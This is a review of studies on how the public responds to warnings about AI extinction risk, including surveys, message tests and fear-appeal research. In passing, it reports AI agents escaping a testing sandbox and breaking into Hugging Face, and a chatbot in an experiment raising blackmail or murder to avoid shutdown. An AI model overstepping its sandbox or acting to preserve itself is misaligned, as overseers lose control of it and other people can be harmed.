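| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | not stated | about +4 | +1.3 |
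| Fox News article, an AI "godfather" on extinction | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |
| Fox News video, the White House's response | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |

Average estimates and average concern rose in all seven groups. Yudkowsky's essay, whose headline called shutting AI down the only way to deal with the threat, raised the average estimate most. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the bluntest warnings repelled readers, but with 50 people in a group, a two-point difference between items means little.

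The second column is the weakest measure. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will probably think of AI when asked what might cause extinction, so that answer is better evidence that they remember the video than that they believe it. Without a control group, the study also can't separate persuasion from demand effects, where participants give the answer they think the researcher wants.

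The Observatory's scoring also hid any backlash among individuals, because it counted participants as affected only if their estimate rose and grouped those whose estimate fell with those whose estimate stayed the same. The share of participants who said AI labs should pause for at least six months fell after a Fox News item, although it rose after most of the others. That fall might be backlash, or it might be three or four people out of 50 changing their minds.

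The Observatory concluded that more trusted outlets are more persuasive, because more than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for the two Fox items. But the items also differed in content, so a fair test would show the same article under two different outlets' names.

### What people say has changed their minds

Noah Wilson wants a mass movement for AI safety, and his *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot testing whether short texts could help build one. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts, without first asking their views. The first reported experts' fears. The second explained how an AI that takes its goals literally might seek resources and resist being switched off. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult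 to run it. The fourth was a story in which people gradually lose control to AI systems. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including entering their payment details.

Respondents then said whether the reading had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. Twenty-one per cent said they were much more concerned, 31 per cent moderately more, 27 per cent slightly more and 2 per cent less, while 19 per cent said their concern was unchanged. Eighty per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation of AI, and 1 per cent said they had become less supportive.

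Wilson's study can't support his claim to have found definitively that short texts can shift concern, mainly because he asked people to report their own change. A person who was already worried may tick "slightly more concerned" after reading something worrying, just to say that they are concerned. Few people keep track of how worried they were three minutes ago, and it seems rude to tell someone that their essay had no effect. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had more reason than most to avoid seeming rude.

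The answer options were also skewed towards "more", with three grades of "more" and only one of "less". Wilson scored them from −1 to +3, so random answers would average +1, and his participants averaged +1.5 on concern. They weren't answering at random, since about 20 of them would then have chosen "less concerned" and only two did. But because the scale's neutral point is unclear, we can't tell from the scores how far people moved.

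Wilson also misreads one of his statistics. He reports an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 for concern and takes it to mean that the texts had a moderate impact. In his analysis, Cohen's f measures how much concern differed between readers of the four texts. It can't show the effect of reading a text compared with reading none, because everyone read one. The differences between the texts were compatible with chance (P = 0.179), though the story about gradual loss of control scored highest.

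His text on experts and AI Impacts' study both told readers that most of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Of the 25 people who read his text, 80 per cent reported more concern and none reported less. In AI Impacts' study, where readers had just written down their own estimates, this argument was the least successful of all. The two texts differed in other ways, but the type of question probably explains much of the gap. A reader can lower a guess from 20 per cent to 10 and still feel more worried, because the danger now seems real.

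### A talk to a willing audience

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The institute has long warned of extinction from AI. Soares talked for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier systems did. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

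Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared anonymous answers given before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

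The most quotable result, a rise in the median estimate from 50 to 70 per cent, exaggerates the change. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and 50 and 70 are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%. Someone who went from 59 to 61 per cent would count as a rise of 20 points, while someone who went from 41 to 59 would count as no change. The median is the middle answer, here the 45th of 89, so one person moving to the next range can shift it by 20 points. The mean, which uses every answer, rose from 50.5 to 56.9.

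Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons for the Harvard audience's high starting point, including the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies and the format of the question. The audience chose from a row of seven options with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle, and people who are unsure often choose the middle. AI researchers in a 2023 survey typed in their own figures, and their median was 5 per cent.

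The most important reason is self-selection. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 82 per cent of those who answered had already heard at least a moderate amount about the argument. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll in July 2023. Afterwards, 96 per cent of the Harvard audience agreed, and the share agreeing strongly had risen from 73 to 85 per cent. Results from an audience like this can show that the argument works on people who came to hear it, but not how it affects the people most likely to find it ridiculous, who stayed away.

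Some people who disliked the talk may also have left before the second survey. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those gave no matching answer afterwards, no doubt some for unrelated reasons. If at least 23 of the 40 lowered their estimates and none raised them, at least as many people would have moved down as up. That seems unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out.

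People who said they knew less about the subject were more likely to change their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard a little, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 7 raised it and 1 lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have appreciated the counterarguments more. That may be true, but if two people change their minds at random, both will lower their estimates one time in four. The whole pattern may also be misleading because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind might well conclude that they had known little before.

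Kestin and Soares also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. Social pressure, which they acknowledge as a limitation, could have raised both their estimates and their confidence. Still, the talk is one reason to doubt that counterarguments always reverse the effect of a warning, as they seemed to in AI Impacts' first round. The Harvard audience heard objections for half an hour, with Soares there to reply, and mostly moved towards his view.

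### Why some Americans reject the statement

Rethink Priorities had found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement and 26 per cent disagreed. To find out why, it asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and had them explain their answers in their own words. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in August 2023, sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some comments falling under several. Those 342 people were 31 per cent of the new sample, which Rethink Priorities did not weight to match the population.

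| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was that the statement ranked AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison many people thought overblown. "It's not nuclear war bad", wrote one. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3 per cent said that something else mattered more, compared with 27.8 per cent of the rest. Only about 7 per cent of everyone Rethink Priorities asked flatly denied that AI would cause extinction, and some of them still wanted controls on AI.

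Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other great threats may provoke backlash, and rightly adds that its data can't show this. Someone may reject the comparison and still be as worried about AI as before. The respondents also answered only once, so we can't tell what they would have thought without the statement.

The critics' three predictions hardly appear in these comments. None of the eight themes is distrust of the people who issued the warning, though the question was about the statement, not its signatories. None is hopelessness either, although one respondent wrote "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes" in a comment that Rethink Priorities filed under benefits. One comment matches the fear that failed predictions reduce credibility. Its writer recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

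"Not yet" is the objection most likely to have weakened since 2023. One respondent couldn't believe AI was dangerous while Siri still failed to transcribe text messages reliably. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, Rethink Priorities warns that respondents' explanations may be rationalisations, and that answering an objection might not change the mind of the person who raised it.

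### How often people moved away from the claim

Two of these studies report how many people raised their estimates and how many lowered them, and Wilson reports how many said they were more or less concerned.

| Study | People | Towards the claim | No change | Away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first round, with counterarguments | 40 | 18% | 30% | 53% |
| AI Impacts, main round, without them | 500 | 20% | 65% | 15% |
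| Kestin and Soares | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% |
| Wilson, self-reported | 100 | 79% | 19% | 2% |

More people moved away from the arguments' conclusion than towards it only when they were also given counterarguments. The 7 per cent at Harvard comes from a self-selected audience, and the 2 per cent in Wilson's pilot comes from people judging their own change on a lopsided scale. None of the 15 newcomers at Harvard moved down, but with a sample that small, the true rate among people like them could still be as high as 18 per cent.

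The 15 per cent in AI Impacts' main round is the most useful figure, because those people had not chosen to hear about extinction and gave an estimate both times. But it includes both people whom the argument put off and people who simply didn't give the same answer twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero, explaining that most people feel AI is heading somewhere good. It is hard to tell what changed that person's answer, or whether they understood the question.

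If 15 per cent of people raised their estimates by chance and 15 per cent lowered them by chance, the arguments convinced 5 per cent and put nobody off. If chance moved 10 per cent each way, the arguments convinced 10 per cent and put off 5 per cent. The published percentages fit both accounts equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would need a group that gave an estimate, read about something unrelated and then gave another estimate. AI Impacts' text about music comes closest, but it opened with a warning that AI might threaten humanity.

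## Message tests that rank extinction against other AI concerns

Campaigners deciding whether to warn about extinction or another AI concern, such as lost jobs, often rely on message tests. These compare how people respond to several messages, often without a control group.

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the test in which existential risk came last. They work for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Seismic Foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Seismic Foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans through five online panels to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

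The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

### How maximum difference scaling works

In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a respondent sees four messages picked at random from the 18, chooses the most compelling and the least compelling, and then gets another four. This avoids two problems with asking people to rate all 18 messages from 1 to 5. Many people give nearly everything a 4 or a 5, and some people give higher ratings overall than others.

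Each respondent answered 15 of these questions, for a total of 15,945. Each question included four of the 18 messages, so each message appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as most compelling minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared. Suppose people chose a message as most compelling 700 times and as least compelling 1,200 times (both figures are invented). Its score would be −500 divided by its 3,540 appearances, or −14 per cent. If everyone chose at random, they would choose each message about 890 times each way, so it would score about zero.

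Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores of the 18 messages (best picks minus worst picks) always add up to zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all 18 are excellent.

With 3,540 appearances, a message's score is accurate to within two or three percentage points. The choice of messages adds more uncertainty, because each theme had only three.

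### Which themes came first and last

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also scored more alike than those on any other topic. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

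A single message, the line about the therapist, did badly enough to lower the average for the whole mental health theme. The other two messages averaged zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more than wording, but with only three messages per theme, it is hard to tell whether people reject the subject of extinction or just those three sentences about it.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the results. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trump voters and the oldest respondents liked the messages about weapons most, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to those about inequality.

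A high score for jobs may not lead to political pressure either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw threats to it as a political issue. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

### Why last place is not evidence of harm

MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. The test had no control group that read no message, so we can't tell whether the extinction messages made people more or less willing to act. The invented figures below give the share of people who would sign a petition after reading each message. They show how two very different situations could produce the same ranking.

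| Message | If every message helps | If some messages do harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Jobs | 20% | 14% |
| Children | 18% | 12% |
| Weapons | 15% | 9% |
| Extinction | 12% | 6% |

The extinction message is modestly successful in the middle column but causes backlash in the right-hand column. The gaps between the four messages are the same in both columns, so a respondent choosing among them would have no reason to choose differently.

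The statistical model that researchers usually fit to such choices has the same limitation. It gives each message a strength u, and the chance that someone picks message 1 from a set of four as the most compelling is e^u₁ / (e^u₁ + e^u₂ + e^u₃ + e^u₄). Adding the same amount c to all four strengths multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^c, which cancels out, so researchers can't tell from the choices whether the messages are all strong or all weak.

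Market researchers have a partial remedy called anchoring. After each set of four, they also ask whether all, some or none of the messages would make the respondent act, which gives the scale a zero point. Anchoring still relies on people to predict their own behaviour.

A randomised trial avoids both problems if one group reads nothing and researchers also record what people do. Consultants already run randomised trials of arguments about AI. In *Persuasion with Precision*, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) ran one on 2,004 British adults to find out which arguments change attitudes.

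### Explanations the ranking cannot check

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of extinction messages to terror management, people's weak grasp of exponential growth, and the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

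The message test recorded which messages people chose but not why, so it doesn't provide evidence for any explanation of their choices. To check the explanation about growth, for instance, a researcher could teach half the respondents how fast repeated doubling adds up, then see whether extinction messages score better with them than with the other half.

Some of the results fit the explanations badly. People over 65 were among the keenest on messages about jobs, although many of them have retired, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people of grandparents' age worry about what AI will do to society. That is plausible, but a theory about one's own life doesn't obviously predict worry about other people. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also bring death to mind, yet they did better than extinction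 messages.

They also discuss an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with mobilising the public about nuclear war. They argue that viewers could relate to nuclear war because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. This may explain why the film felt real, but not why a film full of death didn't drive its audience away.

People may believe the danger exists but care more about something else. Other priorities were the most common reason people gave Rethink Priorities for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken around the start of June 2026, 27 per cent thought that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

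Jain adds that 25 per cent of all voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two. These fractions are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to make little difference to how high people rank AI. If so, persuading more people that the danger is real may do little to mobilise them.

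### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, planned to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described survey experiments with eight conditions, each on a different harm such as lost jobs, AI warfare, surveillance or existential risk. The planned outcomes included what people intended to do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign group.

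In March 2026, the lab ran a preregistered trial on 3,467 British adults, which a technology founder describes in the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). Participants read about harms from AI, and the lab scored how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

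The trial's figures deserve some caution because the post reporting them misdescribes other people's work. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction leaves no hero to cheer or victim to rescue, but their third explanation was the self-reference effect.

The extinction text's score of 14 is hard to interpret without knowing what zero represents. The top theme, the environment, scored exactly 100, so the lab probably scaled the other scores to it. If zero is the willingness of people who read nothing, the extinction text raised willingness about a seventh as much as the environment text did, and there was no backlash. If zero is some other point, the extinction text could have raised or lowered willingness.

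The petition is potentially the best evidence because the lab counted how many people actually signed. But the post gives only a combined figure for all participants, and we would need the share who signed in each group to learn whether mentioning extinction put people off. If the lab kept its planned eight groups and made them equal in size, each had about 430 people. With a quarter of people signing, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a small backlash.

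The author finds the same pattern outside the survey. PauseAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is uneven, since joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition. The Pennsylvanians also had a specific building to oppose and someone nearby who could refuse permission for it.

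Even so, extinction ranked last in both the British trial and the American MaxDiff test, which used different methods. Together they are decent evidence that extinction mobilises people less than the alternatives tested. The rest of the ranking is less consistent. Jobs ranked first in the American test and far behind the environment in the British one, but the American test included no environmental messages.

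### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In a dial test, people listen to a script and continuously turn a dial, or move a slider on a screen, to show how persuasive they find it. Researchers plot the average over time to see which sentences made it rise or fall. The research company Diffusion used this method to test five British policy messages. Its *UK AI Compass Report* concludes that the strongest messages include who is responsible, what choice they are making, what is at stake and what should be done about it. The Center for AI Safety's sentence includes only what is at stake.

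Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the American research firm held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, the dial scores or the sponsor, so readers can't check the firm's claims about the size of any effect.

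The script began with problems people already notice, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to future catastrophes, including AI threatening humans by itself, and ended with proposals for regulation. In the first round, the argument for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

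Between the rounds, the full extent of a break-in by OpenAI agents became public. The agents had escaped the "sandbox", the sealed-off environment where OpenAI was testing them, and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that listeners stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

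The break-in was one of several changes. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users didn't think AI was making them dumber, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The second script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and its sessions took place two or three weeks later, when participants may have seen more news about AI. Any of these differences could have made catastrophe more believable, but the break-in is the most likely cause, given how participants reacted to it.

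Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films make an AI takeover seem like the work of superhero villains. But participants in the second round, who brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, found the danger more plausible. Perhaps films hurt the argument only when listeners have no real examples to consider alongside them.

The first round doesn't show whether conservatives doubted the claim or distrusted the executives. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* helps with this problem by having voters rate quotations from public figures without the speakers' names. A statement that AI works against the working man and is installing a rich and powerful elite was one of the two with the highest net agreement. Voters split almost evenly, 32 per cent to 31, on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that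 developing AI is a moral obligation. Researchers could measure the effect of Altman's name by randomly assigning people to read the same warning with or without it.

Failing to convince conservatives is not backlash, since Engagious doesn't report that they became less worried than before. It also found in the first round that participants supported all six of its proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

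- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks
- AI labs must report worrying incidents
- companies must have a "kill switch" for a crisis
- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips
- states can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- citizens get more say over data centres

This mildly eases the worry that an implausible warning turns listeners against regulation. But every group heard about catastrophe, and support might have been higher without it. The policies on the list were also fairly moderate, and someone who dismisses extinction risk can still want a say over a nearby data centre. Support for a pause in AI development, which wasn't on the list, might depend much more on whether people believe the catastrophe could happen.

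Attitudes to regulation still differed. Conservatives accepted it reluctantly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of that group supported a binding international agreement.

Engagious assumed from the start that a script must establish credibility with present problems before it raises catastrophe, and both rounds followed that order. Because nobody heard extinction first, the sessions can't show that it is a bad opening. In 2025, before the break-in, Trippenbach and colleagues had contrasted concrete concerns about jobs with the abstract risk of extinction. The sessions complicate that contrast, because they suggest that a real incident can make catastrophe feel concrete.

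### Concern, approval and attention

People who find a message least compelling don't necessarily worry least about its subject, but reports of message tests easily turn into claims about what the public fears. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer cites Seismic as saying that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, after lost jobs and the effect on relationships.

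Reports differ on how many people worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues write that the share has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls, including Seismic's. That is about the same as the shares in Seismic's five-country survey who were concerned about jobs (57 per cent) and relationships (60 per cent). But the LessWrong post says Seismic found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The two accounts may rest on different questions, so the wording is worth checking before using either number.

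When people rate each concern separately, the gaps between concerns can be small. The website Clearer Thinking had 403 people rate 16 worries about AI in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored clearly highest, and the rest scored close together. MaxDiff would still have ranked those, and a newspaper might then report that the public cared least about whichever came last.

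People can also like a message without changing their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, who read different texts on AI safety and generally liked them, preferring an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their concern about AI risk trended slightly upwards afterwards, but too weakly to establish that the texts had any effect. The public might move further, since experts have usually made up their minds already, but for both groups approval of a text is a poor guide to its influence.

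Campaigners who make videos judge messages by how many people watch. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told a meeting of content creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot had raised the idea of blackmail to avoid being switched off. The video flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found in the research paper. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told the same meeting that when he says "I think we might all die" to strangers in bars and airports, they ask to hear more.

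Both stories seem to conflict with the idea that people turn away from any mention of death, though a murder is much more concrete than an extinction. Neither man had a comparison group, and strangers who wanted to get away from Ladish may have just been polite. The view count also includes anyone who clicked on "murder" and then decided the channel was exaggerating.

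## Fear, hopelessness and inaction

A person can accept that AI may end humanity and still conclude that nothing can be done about it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that this feeling of powerlessness is one reason extinction messages fail to motivate people.

No published experiment appears to have asked people, after an extinction warning, whether they feel helpless or think the outcome can still change. Kestin and Soares, for example, asked their Harvard audience about probability, confidence and priority. Other researchers have measured related responses, such as whether people think regulation would work and whether they intend to act.

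### What experiments on AI have measured

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises the closest study, her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three said that AI was advancing rapidly and might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version highlighted promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

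The fear article raised perceived risk most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high risk), 9 per cent of its readers chose 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people versus 6. The share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. The fear article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Readers of all three articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency for AI, and the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

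Readers of the fear article and of the hope article also expressed stronger intentions to look for more information and to start conversations about the risks in the next six months. The effects were fairly small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if the articles had made readers fatalistic. Oddly, Roniger does not report the same for the mixed article, which combined the other two, so the effects may be partly due to chance.

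In Roniger's study, people who rated regulation as more effective also supported it more, and she thinks this partly explains why the hope article did at least as well as the fear article. But she could not randomly assign people's beliefs about effectiveness, and people who already favour regulation probably expect it to work. She urges caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she accepts that her articles differed in ways other than the emotion they were meant to evoke.

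A second student project came closer to measuring a sense of control. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes Tabi Ward's honours thesis, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Concern rose after every story, and more so when the story followed one victim than when it gave statistics. The most compelling story was an invented one about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. Ward's analysis included how much control people felt they had, so such a question can be used in a survey about AI. But none of her stories was about extinction, and everyone read a story, so some of the rise in concern may be a demand effect.

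Neither student recorded what people did afterwards. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which reports an experiment about jobs. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement in which a fictitious politician said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none.

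In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of three petitions on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about 3 points.

Even among people who said they would sign a petition, most did not. Almost 43 per cent of respondents said they would sign, and about 3 per cent did. The polling company would not let Battiston and colleagues put the link straight after the question, so respondents reached it only at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the effect of the alarming message on real signatures is unknown.

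Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, give a further reason to distrust measures of opinion. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, chatbots tried to change participants' views or persuade them to act, for example by signing real petitions or giving to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. If this holds for written warnings too, Roniger's readers may have become more worried without becoming more active, and a warning that made people gloomier would not necessarily make them do less.

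### When fear leads to action

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly to get people to stop smoking, attend screenings or use condoms. According to the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, the theory they use most often is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

In Witte's model, a reader first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. Someone who sees little threat ignores the message. Someone who sees a serious threat becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If not, they try to control the fear instead, for example by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating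 them.

This is the best theoretical reason to expect extinction warnings to backfire. The Center for AI Safety's statement describes an enormous threat but gives readers no action to judge, whereas a pandemic warning comes with advice such as washing your hands.

The largest review supports part of the model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 independent samples with a total of 27,372 people. The studies compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The first group's attitudes, intentions and behaviour were 0.29 standard deviations closer to what the message recommended. If answers on a 0-to-10 scale typically lie two points from the average, that is a difference of about 0.6 points.

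Frightening messages that said the recommended response would work had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for those that did not. That assurance helped, as Witte predicted, but messages without it still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear backfired.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a less encouraging result in *Threatening Communication*. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour rather than attitudes or intentions, and found six. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Six experiments are few, but they test Witte's claim more directly than the larger review does. They suggest that fear without a workable response doesn't change behaviour, but not that it backfires.

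The gap between the two reviews matters for AI. A leaflet that frightens smokers may leave out any statement about efficacy, but smokers already know that quitting would help. Most people who read about extinction from AI have no obvious equivalent of quitting, and whatever they do will work only if governments and companies also act. The 0.21 figure may therefore be too optimistic for extinction warnings.

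A warning about extinction can also tell people that the risk can be reduced, though, as the Engagious script did by ending with policies. Those sessions had no comparison group that heard about catastrophe without the policies.

### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues base their prediction that the public will dismiss extinction messages on terror management theory, which has weaker support. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s, proposing that people manage their fear of death by valuing things that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion. According to the theory, people who are thinking about death push the thought away, perhaps by telling themselves that it is a long way off. Later they cling more tightly to their culture and judge its critics more harshly.

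In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and the other half about something harmless, such as watching television. Everyone then reads an essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it. Terror management theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay's author more strongly. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) pooled 277 such experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35, which is large by the standards of social psychology.

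In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated the essay experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories had advice from the original researchers and others did not. Neither group reproduced the effect.

In *A Word of Caution about Many Labs 4*, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) argued that an early version of that work had departed from its own preregistered plan by keeping laboratories with too few participants, and that the effect appeared in the remaining laboratories when they followed the original researchers' advice. Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many rules about whom to include. Most versions gave evidence against the effect, and the estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations. The most likely explanation for the earlier success is that researchers ran many small experiments and journals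 mostly published the ones that found the effect.

Even if the effect is real, it concerns how people judge critics of their country after thinking about their own death, so it isn't evidence that people dismiss warnings. The idea that people push thoughts of death away is more relevant, and some of the Americans who told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat yet may have been doing that. But in 2023 it was also an ordinary opinion that chatbots were not yet a threat.

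### What dire climate messages do

The experiment that best supports critics of doom-laden messages is about climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) suspected that dire predictions contradict the belief that the world is fair, since climate change will harm children who did nothing to cause it. They thought people who hold that belief strongly might protect it by deciding that the predictions are false.

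Researchers first measured how strongly 97 students at Berkeley believed in a just world and how sceptical they were about global warming. The students then read an article that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Scepticism fell among those who read about solutions, but the dire ending caused backlash in the strict sense among strong believers in a just world, who became more sceptical.

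In Feinberg and Willer's second experiment, 45 volunteers from around the United States unscrambled sentences. Some had sentences suggesting that the world is just, and others had sentences suggesting that it is not. All of them then watched videos with an alarming message about the climate. Those who had worked on the "just" sentences became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Because everyone saw the warning, the experiment can't show what people would have thought without it.

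Both samples are very small. With 45 people split between two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is twice the average effect in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review. When a study that small finds a significant effect, chance has usually made the effect look larger than it is.

Later studies of climate messages have had mixed results. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope*, compared an optimistic message about progress in cutting emissions with a pessimistic one. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and it motivated them less.

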